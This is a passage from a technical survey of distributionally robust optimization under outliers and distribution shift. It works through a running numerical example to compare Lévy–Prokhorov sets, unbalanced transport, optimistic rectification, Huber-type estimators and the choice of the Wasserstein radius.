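An estimate can be inaccurate even when the upper bound on its loss is tight. In the running example, suppose outcomes can lie anywhere from −1 to 100, with $\rho=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Under squared loss, the adversary keeps the existing outliers and moves another 5% of the mass to 100, so the learner picks 9.95, which is further from the truth than the plain average of 5. If the range is −100 to 100, the learner picks 0, but only because the adversary can now move mass to either end.

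Bennouna and Van Parys acknowledge that their method gives more influence to points with large losses, whereas robust statistics tries to suppress outliers. They argue that suppression is sound only with a structural assumption about the clean data, such as bounded variance, because without one the learner has no basis for calling any point an outlier. In the running example, without the limit on variance, the data could equally well come from a true distribution with 10% of its mass at 100.

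### Adding an allowance for sampling error

A third source of error is that the sample is finite. Bennouna and Van Parys handle it separately, with KL divergence, which suits random sampling better than measurement error. Their holistic robust method takes the worst case over every $P'$ that satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P')\le r$ for some distribution $Q$ in the Lévy–Prokhorov set around the data. Here $Q$ represents the unobserved clean sample, and $P'$ represents the distribution that produced it.

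This set can contain continuous distributions, unlike a KL ball around the data, because the small shifts can spread each data point over a neighbourhood before the KL step. If an adversary corrupts the distribution before sampling, the KL step comes before the small shifts.

The worst case can also be computed in two steps. The learner first finds the worst distribution in the Lévy–Prokhorov set, then solves a one-variable convex problem to find the worst case over a KL ball around that distribution. For the ten losses with a largest possible loss of 10, the first step gives a worst-case loss of 6.4 when no shift is allowed. A sampling allowance of $r=0.05$ raises this to 7.2.

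With $n$ observations, the probability that the reported worst case falls below the true expected loss for at least one model is at most $e^{-rn+O(1)}$. The $O(1)$ term does not depend on the number or complexity of the models, which is unusual for a guarantee that covers all models at once, but it does depend on the space of outcomes. In the finite-sample version, the learner enlarges $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ by a small $\delta$, and the exponent becomes $-rn+m\log(4/\delta)$, where $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover that space.

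Fifty balls are enough for outcomes between 0 and 1 with $\delta=0.01$, so the extra term is about 300. With 1,000 observations and a failure probability of 5%, $r$ must be about 0.30, compared with 0.003 without the extra term. The number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the guarantee is mainly asymptotic.

### Prediction sets

Lévy–Prokhorov sets are a natural fit for conformal prediction because it relies on a quantile, which, unlike an average, is not sensitive to how far away an outlier lies. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels for each new case instead of a single guess. The learner scores held-out examples by how badly the model's prediction fits the true label and takes, say, the 90th percentile of these scores as a threshold. The prediction set for a new case contains every label that scores below the threshold, and it includes the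 true label about 90% of the time if new cases resemble the held-out ones.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, work out what happens when new cases differ. If the score has slope at most $s$ as a function of the data, a shift of $\rho$ in the data changes the score by at most $s\rho$. A complicated shift in images and labels therefore reduces to a shift in one number. With $\rho$ now measured in units of the score, the largest possible quantile at level $u$ is

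$$\sup_Q\mathrm{Quant}_u(Q)=\mathrm{Quant}_{u+\varepsilon}(P)+\rho.$$

Contamination raises the level of the quantile, and local shift raises the threshold itself.

Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\rho=0.1$. The ordinary threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9. In the worst case, only 75% of the true labels would score below it, because the shift lowers coverage by 10 percentage points and the contamination lowers it by another 5. The robust threshold is the 95th percentile plus 0.1, or 1.05.

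This needs neither a limit on variance nor a bounded range, because the replaced cases count as misses whatever their scores. But $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than the allowed error rate. With contamination of 10% or more, no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage if scores are unbounded. These results also place the contamination in the new cases, so they do not directly address outliers among the held-out scores.

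*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a vehicle planning a path among pedestrians and other vehicles. A generative model produces synthetic trajectories that match an observable condition such as traffic density. The planner uses prediction errors on these trajectories to draw safety regions around the other agents' predicted positions. The Lévy–Prokhorov allowance covers the remaining difference between synthetic and real behavior.

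### Charging for changes of mass

All of these sets need a definite $\varepsilon$. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, replace the limit on discarded mass with a charge. An adversary first reweights the data into some distribution $\bar P$, paying $\kappa$ times the KL divergence, and then transports $\bar P$ to $Q$ at the usual cost $c$:

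$$\inf_{\bar P,\;\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(\xi,\xi')]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\,\|\,\hat P_n).$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over transport plans between $Q$ and $\bar P$. Removing an $\varepsilon$ share of the data adds $\kappa\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$ to the distance, so in the running example the true distribution is at a distance of $0.051\kappa$ no matter where the outliers lie.

A set based on this distance contains the truth but also the contaminated data. As in the other methods, the learner needs some prior knowledge to exclude the latter. Wang, Shen and colleagues subtract from the loss a function $h(\xi)$ that is large at suspicious points, such as a multiple of the distance from an estimated centre. They then fix the transport price $\lambda$ instead of the radius, as Sinha and colleagues did for neural networks. The worst case becomes

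$$\lambda\kappa\,\log\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda\kappa}\sup_\xi\big[\ell(\theta,\xi)-h(\xi)-\lambda c(\xi,\xi_i)\big]\Big).$$

When $\lambda$ is large, each data point has weight $\exp(-h(\xi_i)/\lambda\kappa)$. This weighting works like a smooth version of the CVaR in the dual of Nietert and colleagues, reducing the influence of suspicious points gradually instead of dropping them at a cutoff set by $\varepsilon$. The weighting also suits stochastic gradient methods, which process one data point at a time.

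The weights can be very effective. With $\lambda=10$, $\kappa=6$ and $h$ equal to five times the distance from the centre, as in the paper's regression tests, a point at 100 in the running example gets a weight of 0.0002 and a good point gets 0.92. Under absolute loss, the learner picks 0.004 if the centre is at its true value of 0, and 0.75 if the centre is at 0.15, the coarse estimate from trimming. Both choices have the smallest possible expected absolute loss, but the learner's choice can depend strongly on the assumed centre.

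The function $h$ must also grow faster than the loss. Under squared loss, the point at 100 contributes a loss of about 10,000 and a penalty of only 500, so the exponential would magnify the outlier instead of suppressing it. The learner minimizes the worst case of $\ell-h$, so one must add the expected value of $h$ on clean data to the reported value to get an upper bound on the expected loss. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove duality and show that their algorithm converges, but they give no bound on excess risk to compare with $\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$.

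## The case for removing outliers first and guarding against later shift separately

Without the outliers at 100, the running example contains only −1 and +1 in equal shares. A $W_2$ ball of radius 0.1 around these points covers the uniform shift of 0.1 that might occur at deployment. The learner then picks 0, with a worst-case expected loss of $(1+0.1)^2=1.21$, whereas the ordinary ball of radius 22.1 around the contaminated data led to an estimate of 5 and a worst-case expected loss of 1,932. Some researchers therefore favor removing the outliers first and using the ball only to guard against later changes.

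### Who moves first

Blanchet and colleagues argue for this division from the order of events. A shift at deployment comes after the learner has committed to a model and can depend on that model, so the learner has to prepare for the worst case. Contamination of the training data happens before the learner chooses a model. The data still carry information about the clean distribution, and the learner can try to undo the damage.

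To do so, the learner defines a rectification set $\mathcal{R}(\hat P_n)$, which contains the distributions that the data might have had before contamination. The learner then chooses the model and the clean distribution together, making the expected loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}(\hat P_n)}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)].$$

This min-min problem is optimistic, whereas the min-max problem of DRO is pessimistic, so the two can give different estimates even with the same set. In the running example, let the set contain every distribution obtained by deleting 5% of the observed mass and rescaling the rest. Solving the min-min problem deletes the points at 100, because that lowers the squared loss most, and gives an estimate of 0. In the min-max problem, an adversary deletes the points with the lowest loss, which are good points at +1. The outliers' share then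 rises from 5% to 5.3%, and the estimate is 5.21, slightly worse than the plain average.

The order of events explains why cleaning is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the most favourable explanation of the data is true. Suppose an optimistic learner allows for 10% contamination when only 5% of the points are bad. After deleting all the outliers, it deletes another 5% from one side of the good data, because an uneven split has a smaller variance. Its estimate is then −0.056 or +0.056, depending on which side it trims, and the two are equally favourable. It reports an expected loss of 0.997 when the true figure is 1.003. The error is small here, but an optimistic value is not a safe upper bound on the true loss.

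There is one setting in which optimism is provably as good as any method. Blanchet and colleagues derive from earlier work a result for estimating a mean when the clean data are sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ and the contamination is at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. With high probability, the optimistic estimate is within a constant times

$$\sigma\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}+\sqrt{d/n}\Big)$$

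of the true mean, which is the best possible rate. But the rectification set in this result contains only resilient distributions, those whose mean barely changes when one deletes a small share of their mass. The optimist therefore needs an assumption about the clean data too.

### Three ways to be optimistic

Jiang and Xie, whose work Blanchet and colleagues describe, let the learner reweight the data. They minimize $\sum_i\omega_i(\theta-\xi_i)^2$ over both $\theta$ and positive weights that satisfy $\sum_i 1/\omega_i=n^2$. For a fixed $\theta$, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances $|\theta-\xi_i|$, and substituting them gives

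$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\theta-\xi_i|\Big)^2.$$

The minimizer is the median. Squared loss with friendly weights has become absolute loss, and in the running example the estimate is +1.

A learner can also be optimistic about transport, by moving the data to wherever they fit best within a Wasserstein budget. With squared loss and $W_2$ this achieves nothing in the running example. The best plan pulls every point towards $\theta$ in proportion to its distance, the loss becomes $(S(\theta)-\rho)^2$, where $S(\theta)$ is the root mean squared error on the data, and for any radius below 21.8 the estimate is still 5. $W_1$ works much better. If each unit of distance costs $\lambda$, a point at distance $r$ from the estimate contributes

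$$\min_{0\le m\le r}\big\{(r-m)^2+\lambda m\big\}=\begin{cases}r^2 & r\le\lambda/2,\\ \lambda r-\lambda^2/4 & r>\lambda/2.\end{cases}$$

Apart from a factor of 2, this is Huber's 1964 loss. With $\lambda=4$, the estimate is 0.11, and the learner moves the outliers from 100 to within 2 of it. The moves use a $W_1$ budget of 4.9, close to the distance of 5 between the observed and true distributions.

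Zhai and colleagues combined optimism about the training data with pessimism about deployment in 2021. Their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), minimizes

$$\inf_{P'}\;\sup_{D(Q\,\|\,P')\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)],$$

where $P'$ ranges over what remains after deleting an $\varepsilon$ share of the data and $D$ is a divergence based on likelihood ratios, such as KL. The learner picks the most favourable remainder, and an adversary then reweights it. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss, discards the $\varepsilon$ share with the highest losses and takes a gradient step on the robust loss of the rest. It cannot protect against small movements of the data, as Nietert and colleagues point out, because a likelihood-ratio divergence only allows reweighting.

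### Outliers with unremarkable losses

Li and colleagues describe a case in which discarding the points with the highest losses removes the wrong ones. Their example has $d=10{,}000$ dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The clean points are standard normal, so nearly all of them lie at a distance of about 100 from the origin. The outliers all lie at 100 on the first axis, so they are about as far from the origin as the clean points.

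The contaminated mean is at 5 on the first axis. The squared distance from there is $95^2=9{,}025$ to an outlier and about 10,025 to a typical good point. The algorithm therefore discards good points and keeps every outlier, so the estimate rises to about 5.3 and stays there.

A better optimizer would not fix this, although Li and colleagues present it as a fault of the algorithm. Deleting all the outliers leaves an average loss of 10,000. Keeping them and deleting the most distant good points leaves about 9,957, so the contaminated estimate scores better on the optimistic objective. DORO's theoretical guarantee still holds, but only because it depends on the size of the loss. Here it bounds the excess risk at about 9,000, while the actual excess risk is 28.

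A pessimist does better here, with an estimate of about 1.5, because the outliers have low losses and an adversary who can delete 5% of the data deletes most of them.

The outliers do stand out along the first axis, where the observed variance is about 476, compared with below 1 in every perpendicular direction. Iterative filtering assumes that clean data have limited variance in every direction, so it finds the outliers immediately.

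### Estimating a mean at every training step

Li and colleagues build a learning method on such filters. They propose two sanity checks for any method that claims to handle both outliers and later shift. If there is no shift, the problem should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning, and if there are no outliers, it should reduce to ordinary DRO. Their formulation passes both by construction, because it places a $W_1$ ball around the clean distribution $P$, although the learner sees only contaminated data:

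$$\min_w\;\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w;x,y)].$$

For a linear predictor and a convex loss with slope at most $\zeta$, the worst case equals the average loss under the clean distribution $P$ plus the penalty $\rho\,\zeta\|w\|_s$ derived earlier. The learner only has to minimize this sum, and outliers cannot distort the penalty because it is a known function of the weights and does not depend on the data.

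Estimating a mean is much easier than repairing the whole distribution. If the clean data have bounded covariance, a filter can estimate their mean with an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in any dimension $d$, but no method can guarantee a $W_1$ error below order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ for the distribution. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the training problem so that it requires only an estimate of a mean.

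A convex loss with bounded slope is the upper envelope of its tangent lines. For a label $y$ and a prediction $z$,

$$\ell_y(z)=\max_{|a|\le\zeta}\{a z-\ell_y^*(a)\},$$

where $a$ is the slope of a tangent and $\ell_y^*$, the convex conjugate, fixes its height. With one slope $a_i$ per data point, the average loss becomes

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_N}\Big\{w\cdot\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i x_i\Big)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_{y_i}^*(a_i)\Big\}.$$

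The weights $w$ interact with the data only through the mean of the products $a_ix_i$. The algorithm alternates between updating $w$, using a robust estimate of this mean instead of the plain mean, and updating the slopes $a_i$, using the raw data with outliers included. A bad point can corrupt only its own slope, and therefore only its own product, which the filter is designed to remove.

The slopes change at every step and depend on all the earlier steps, so the products cannot be specified in advance, but Li and colleagues prove that the filter still works. Multiplying each clean $x_i$ by a bounded number raises the mean square in any direction by at most a factor of the bound squared, so the clean products also have limited spread. The robust mean is therefore accurate to order $\sigma\zeta\sqrt\varepsilon$ at every step, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the clean features in each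 direction.

The regression example with a true slope of 1 shows what filtering adds to a loss of limited slope. Suppose 5% of the points are at $x=100$, $y=-10{,}000$, the loss is absolute loss, and the fitted slope starts at 0. The product of the loss's slope and $x$ is then −1 at every good point and +100 at every outlier. The plain mean of these products is $-0.95+5=4.05$, which pushes the fitted slope down. A filter that removes the outliers gives a mean of −1, which pushes the fitted slope up towards the true value.

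Adding the penalty does not correct the slope if the outliers are still in the data. With an ordinary $W_1$ ball around the contaminated data, the slope is −100 for any radius below 4.05 and zero for any radius above it, so no radius gives a slope near 1. With the same penalty on the clean data, the slope is exactly 1 for any radius below 1 and zero for any radius above that.

The main theorem states that, with high probability, the worst-case loss of the chosen model exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times

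$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|w^*\|_2\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $w^*$ are the best weights. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.22. The result holds under strong contamination and requires no assumption about the labels. The sample size must be of order $d\log d/\varepsilon$. The number of training steps is of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, regardless of the dimension.

The theorem applies only to linear predictors and convex losses with bounded slope, which rules out neural networks and squared error. Using $W_2$ would make the worst-case squared error finite, but the penalty would then multiply the prediction error on the data, so the objective would no longer be a sum over data points plus a fixed penalty. The guarantee also allows only the features to shift at deployment, although Li and colleagues note that the penalty formula extends to shifting labels in regression. The theorem also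 assumes that the uncorrupted training points are exact. It does not apply if a thermometer adds 0.1 to every training reading, because every point is then corrupted.

### Does a combined set favour the outliers?

Nietert and colleagues use a combined set that allows both small shifts and an $\varepsilon$ share of outliers. Li and colleagues developed their method partly because they think this set suits outliers at deployment, not outliers in the training data. Their most serious objection concerns the limit as the Wasserstein radius goes to zero, where they prove that the worst case over the set becomes the total variation formula, a CVaR plus a term for the largest possible loss. For the one-sided set used in computation, which only deletes observed mass, the limit is the CVaR alone. Both formulas give extra weight to points with large losses, which is the opposite of the aim of robust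 statistics.

The proofs are correct, but they concern a set with no limit on the spread of the clean data. Li and colleagues write the combined set without that limit in their main text. In the appendix, they describe moment constraints as "aids for computation" and not as part of the definition. For the computational version, they start with the limit and then let it go to infinity, on the grounds that a learner may know little about the clean data.

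Nietert and colleagues instead define the set to include only a class of plausible clean distributions, before they discuss computation. They call moment assumptions "necessary for meaningful outlier-robust estimation guarantees".

The running example shows how much the limit matters. Set $\rho=0$, let the adversary delete 5% of the mass, and put the outliers at $M$ instead of 100. Without a limit on spread, the adversary keeps every outlier and the learner picks $(M-1)/19$. Now require the mean square of every distribution in the set to be at most $s$. The good points have a mean square of 1, so at most a share $(s-1)/(M^2-1)$ of the mass can remain at $M$. When this limit binds, the learner picks

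$$\frac{s-1}{M+1}.$$

As the outliers move away, the estimate now improves. With $s=2$, twice the true value:

| Method | Estimate, outliers at 4.5 | Estimate, outliers at 100 | Estimate, outliers at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.23 | 5 | 50 |
| Worst case over deletions, no limit on spread | 0.18 | 5.21 | 52.6 |
| Worst case over deletions, mean square at most 2 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
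| Trimming the 5% of points farthest from the median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outliers at about 4.5 do the most damage to the learner with the limit, because that is as far out as they can be before the limit binds, but the excess risk there is still only 0.03. The objection therefore holds only if the limit is removed from the set Nietert and colleagues defined.

The limit has to be reasonably tight, though. A learner who set $s$ to the mean square of the observed data, 501, would pick 4.95, and above 527 the limit has no effect. The objection would stand if the learner knew nothing about the clean data's spread, but not knowing the spread doesn't force the learner to drop the limit. Nietert and colleagues show that a learner who knows the size of the small shifts can match their error bounds, up to constant factors, by knowing either $\varepsilon$ or the spread. The bound of Li and colleagues also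 grows with the clean data's spread, although their filter takes only $\varepsilon$ and the data as inputs.

Trimming has the smallest error in the table, but it depends on choosing the right $\varepsilon$. If 6% of the points are at 100 and the learner trims 5%, the estimate is 1.05. For the same data, the combined set with a mean square of at most 2 is empty at $\rho=0$, because no permitted deletion brings the mean square down to 2. The learner gets no estimate but finds out that the assumptions are wrong.

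In practice the two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. The computational version of the combined set measures spread from a centre that the learner has already estimated by trimming or filtering, so some robust estimation takes place before the adversary moves.

### Mean estimation and the number of dimensions

Li and colleagues also object that the combined set fails at estimating a mean, the most basic task in robust statistics. They show that under squared loss, with any order $p<2$, the worst case is infinite for every estimate. Their proof again leaves out the limit on spread. If every distribution in the set has a root mean square distance of at most $\sigma$ from a centre $z_0$, then the expected squared loss of $\theta$ cannot exceed $(\sigma+\|\theta-z_0\|)^2$. In the running example, with a $W_1$ radius above zero and a mean square of at most 2, the learner picks 0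 and reports a worst-case loss of 2.

The objection is partly right, because for data with bounded covariance the squared-error bound of Nietert and colleagues does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Li and colleagues cite a method by Pittas and Pensia that estimates the mean to within order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\rho$ when the data contain both outliers and small $W_1$ errors, so a dedicated estimator has the better guarantee for this task. The algorithm of Li and colleagues excludes squared loss, so it does not cover mean estimation.

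For general losses, the error bound for the combined set grows with the dimension of the data, as it must for any method. This remaining objection does not apply to the setting of Li and colleagues, who consider only linear predictors. The loss of a linear predictor depends on the data through one or two numbers, the prediction and perhaps the label, so the outlier term of Nietert and colleagues is $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$ with $k$ equal to 1 or 2, which is the same rate as $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The factors multiplying these rates also agree, since the slope of the best model's loss as a function of the features is at most $\zeta\|w^*\|_2$.

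The dimension does matter for finite samples. The guarantee of Nietert and colleagues includes the Wasserstein distance between the clean sample and its distribution, which is of order $\sqrt d\,n^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about $10^{15}$ observations, ignoring constants. In the same dimension and also ignoring constants, the theorem of Li and colleagues requires about 460 observations at $\varepsilon=0.05$. Nietert and colleagues note that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ can be enough when the true distribution and the losses are well behaved, so the figure of $10^{15}$ may be due more to the proof than to the method.

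The two guarantees also bound different losses. Nietert and colleagues bound the loss under the clean distribution and use $\rho$ to account for small errors in the training data. Li and colleagues bound the worst-case loss in a ball around the clean distribution and use $\rho$ to account for shift at deployment. A learner with slightly inaccurate training data needs the combined set or something like it, but one with a linear model and data that are accurate apart from a few gross errors can use the simpler method.

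### Worst-case reasoning over confidence sets

In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) try to derive robust statistics from worst-case reasoning alone. They reject the premise that training outliers call for optimism, and complain that optimistic methods are credible because they resemble estimators already known to work.

They start from a confidence set, a set of distributions that contains the truth with high probability. Suppose the clean distribution belongs to a known family $P_\theta$, such as all normal distributions with variance 1. The set keeps every $\theta$ for which some distribution $Q$ satisfies

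$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q)\le r\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{TV}(Q,P_\theta)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $Q$ is a candidate for the contaminated distribution that produced the sample. The total variation condition allows for contamination, and the KL condition allows for sampling error. Chan and colleagues require the probability that a confidence set misses the truth to fall faster than $e^{-rn}$. They prove that any set that meets this requirement and varies continuously with the data must contain theirs for every possible sample. For continuous outcomes, their own set is slightly too small to meet the requirement, but an arbitrarily small enlargement fixes this.

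The worst-case loss depends on the choice of family. If the family includes every distribution, the worst-case squared loss is infinite, as it is over a total variation ball. Suppose instead that the learner in the running example knows that the clean data take two values, $m-1$ and $m+1$, with equal probability, but does not know $m$. With unlimited data and $r=0$, the only candidate within total variation 0.05 of the observed distribution is $m=0$. The confidence set then contains only the true distribution, so a learner that minimizes the worst-case loss picks 0.

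This is a strong reply to the argument from the order of events. Pessimism succeeds here because the learner knows enough about the clean data, but optimism fails in the 10,000-dimensional example because the learner assumes too little about it. What the learner knows about the clean distribution seems to matter more than whether it takes a minimum or a maximum.

Chan and colleagues also recover Huber's estimator. Suppose the clean data are normal with variance 1 and a mean of either $-\Delta$ or $+\Delta$. An adversary contaminates both distributions, within the allowed $\varepsilon$, to make them as hard to tell apart as possible. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two contaminated distributions is linear in $\xi$ near the centre and constant beyond a cutoff. If this function is used to score each point's deviation from an estimate of the mean, Huber's estimator is the estimate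 at which the scores sum to zero. A point at 100 then has no more influence than a point at the cutoff. No fixed-width interval around a continuously varying estimator can be narrower than the interval around Huber's estimator and keep the same guarantee.

The mean and the median are limiting cases. Without contamination, the best estimator for normal data is the mean. If the learner requires only that the probability of missing the truth goes to zero, however slowly, the best estimator is the median. For 5% contamination in total variation, the median's interval has a half-width of 0.126, which more data does not reduce.

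Contamination also limits how much confidence is possible. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the failure probability of a finite-width interval cannot fall faster than about $e^{-0.83n}$. The chance of drawing a sample with at least half bad points falls at this rate, and in such a sample the bad points can be indistinguishable from the good ones.

The link to Huber's estimator holds only for one-dimensional data from symmetric, log-concave families of known shape. Beyond that, the smallest confidence set is usually impractical to compute, because restricting it to a family can make it non-convex. In one example with normal data and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the set consists of two separate intervals, from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2. Huber's interval runs from −2 to 2 and includes the gap between them.

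The theory also makes no allowance for later shift away from the clean distribution. A learner could allow for it by drawing a Wasserstein ball around every distribution in the confidence set and taking the worst case over all the balls. In the running example with the two-point family, there is only one ball, and it is centred on the true distribution, like the one the learner obtained by removing the outliers first.

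## What a larger radius costs in statistical accuracy

After removing the outliers, the learner still has to choose the radius of the ball around the remaining data. Gao (2020) explains in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a very small radius gives little more than empirical risk minimization, while a very large one makes the model too cautious. The smallest safe radius depends on the guarantee required.

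### Covering the distribution or only the decision

The stricter standard requires the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability. The worst-case loss is then a valid upper bound for all models and losses simultaneously, regardless of their complexity. Kuhn and colleagues give the required radius when the true distribution has light tails, meaning that $\mathbb{E}\exp(\|\xi\|^\alpha)$ is finite for some $\alpha>p$. For $W_1$ in dimension $d>2$, this radius is of order $n^{-1/d}$.

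A volume argument shows why the rate is so slow. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over the $d$-dimensional unit cube. The region within distance $r$ of at least one of $n$ observations has volume at most a constant times $nr^d$. If $r$ is much smaller than $n^{-1/d}$, most of the cube is further than $r$ from every observation, so any plan that turns the sample into the true distribution must move most of the mass at least that far. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions.

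The looser standard requires only that the chosen model's true loss not exceed the worst-case loss the learner reports for it. Gao proves that for $p$ between 1 and 2, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, achieves this for all models at once, apart from a remainder of order $1/n$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $d=10$, and ignoring constants, the radius is 0.50 under the stricter standard and 0.032 under the looser one.

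The gap arises because an average converges much faster than a whole distribution. If a loss has slope at most $L$ and the data are well behaved, its average over $n$ draws typically differs from its expectation by at most order $L/\sqrt n$, in any dimension. Taking the worst case over a $W_1$ ball of radius $\rho$ adds at most $\rho L$ to the average loss, so a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough to cover this difference.

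"Well behaved" is a real restriction. For $W_2$, the true distribution $P$ must satisfy a transport inequality, which says that for some constant $c$ and every distribution $Q$,

$$W_2(Q,P)\le\sqrt{c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

The standard normal distribution satisfies this with $c=2$. A distribution with half its mass at −1 and half at +1 does not satisfy it for any $c$, because moving a small share $\delta$ of the mass from one point to the other gives a squared distance of $4\delta$ but a KL divergence of only about $2\delta^2$. The losses must also have bounded slopes for $W_1$, or gradients that change at a bounded rate for $W_2$, and the family of models must not be too rich. Nietert and colleagues (2024) remark that the assumptions on the distribution are hard to verify.

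The constants also affect the size of the radius. In 2023, Nietert and colleagues restated one of Gao's results with its constants. For ten standard normal features, weights of length at most 1 and 99% confidence, the formula gives a radius of at least 2.1 at $n=1{,}000$. Their covering guarantee requires 100 times the expected distance between the sample and its distribution. The figures of 0.50 and 0.032 therefore describe how the radii shrink with more data and are not suitable as settings. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find that the theoretical covering radius gives over-conservative solutions in practice and recommend the bootstrap or cross-validation instead.

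The running example without outliers shows the difference between the standards. With 100 clean draws of −1 and +1, the sample mean is within about 0.2 of zero 95% of the time. At a sample mean of 0.2, 60% of the points are at +1. Restoring the fair split means moving 10% of the mass a distance of 2, so the $W_2$ ball needs a radius of $\sqrt{0.1\times4}=0.63$ to contain the true distribution. But the learner's estimate of 0.2 has a true loss of 1.04 and an average loss on the sample of 0.96, and a radius of 0.04 is enough to raise the reported loss to the true loss. The looser standard is unusually easy to meet with two-point data. For 100 standard normal draws, it requires a radius of about 0.13, because the sample variance is also uncertain.

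The same example shows that the radius needed to cover the true distribution can shrink slowly even in one dimension. The $W_2$ distance between the empirical and true distributions is the square root of twice the sample mean's error, so it shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Kuhn and colleagues state a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for one-dimensional data for every order $p$, which is correct for $W_1$ but not for $W_2$.

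A small radius is easier to justify with linear structure than with a transport inequality. Kuhn and colleagues report a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for linear prediction and $n^{-1/k}$ for losses that depend on $k$ linear features of the data, with $k$ between 2 and $d$. For $k=3$ and $n=1{,}000$, the latter is 0.1. Nietert and colleagues proved in 2024 that an ordinary $W_1$ ball of this smaller radius works, even though the true distribution may lie outside it. If every $k$-dimensional projection of the sample is within $\rho$ of the same projection of the true distribution, then for any given model one can move the sample points only along the $k$ features that the model uses, until those features have their true distribution. The resulting distribution is inside the ball, and the model has exactly the same expected loss on it as on the true distribution.

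Gao also describes an approach by Jose Blanchet and coauthors in which the ball only has to contain some distribution for which the truly best model is optimal. For estimating a mean under squared loss, any distribution with the right mean qualifies. The nearest such distribution is the sample shifted by the error of the sample mean, so the radius equals the size of that error. The error is about $\sqrt{10/1{,}000}=0.1$ for 1,000 observations in ten dimensions with unit variance in each. In general, this result holds only in the limit of large samples with the dimension fixed.

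*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explicitly distinguishes covering the whole distribution from covering only the reported loss, for problems where the radius varies from case to case. One model predicts the nominal distribution and a second predicts the radius. A step borrowed from conformal prediction then uses held-out data to correct the predicted radius.

### The price of a fixed radius

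For estimating a mean, the radius affected only the reported loss. In regression it also changes the model. Let $y=w_0x+\text{noise}$, where $x$ and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the adversary move $x$ but not $y$ within a $W_2$ ball of radius $\rho$. With unlimited data, the penalty formula derived earlier gives a worst-case loss of

$$\Big(\sqrt{1+(w_0-w)^2}+\rho|w|\Big)^2.$$

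For positive $w_0$, setting the derivative to zero gives $(w_0-w)/\sqrt{1+(w_0-w)^2}=\rho$, and therefore

$$w_0-w=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

provided that $w_0$ is larger than this. Otherwise the learner picks a slope of zero.

At $\rho=0.1$ the estimated slope is too small by 0.1005. Least squares has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so at 100 observations the bias is about as large as the sampling error. At 10,000 observations the standard error is 0.01 and the bias is ten times as large. The bias then adds about 100 times as much excess risk as sampling error does.

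| Radius $\rho$ | Slope too small by | Excess risk without shift | Sample size at which the standard error equals the bias | Worst-case loss of the true slope, $w_0=1$ | Worst-case loss of the robust slope, $w_0=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 399 | 1.103 | 1.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.010 | 99 | 1.210 | 1.199 |
| 0.25 | 0.258 | 0.067 | 15 | 1.563 | 1.484 |
| 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.333 | 3 | 2.250 | 1.866 |

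The last two columns show what the learner gets in return. At $\rho=0.1$ the worst-case loss falls by 0.011, and the loss without any shift rises by 0.010. This trade is worthwhile only if the learner thinks a shift close to the worst case is about as likely as no shift.

The bias is the same amount for every slope that is not shrunk to zero. It reduces a slope of 10 by 1%, but a slope of 0.1 is estimated as zero. A fixed radius therefore does the most harm to estimates of weak relationships, which a large sample is usually meant to detect.

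If the ball is there only to deal with sampling error, its radius should shrink as the sample size $n$ grows. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same three regimes that Tsang and Shehadeh found for mixtures, so the radius must shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ to keep the bias from dominating.

### When the deployment distribution really does shift

A shift at deployment does not shrink as the training sample grows, so a radius meant to cover it should not shrink either. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (August 2026) worked out how such a radius affects the loss under one particular target distribution. Earlier guarantees bounded the loss either without a shift or under the worst distribution in the set. Those bounds only get worse as the radius grows, so they give no reason to choose a large one.

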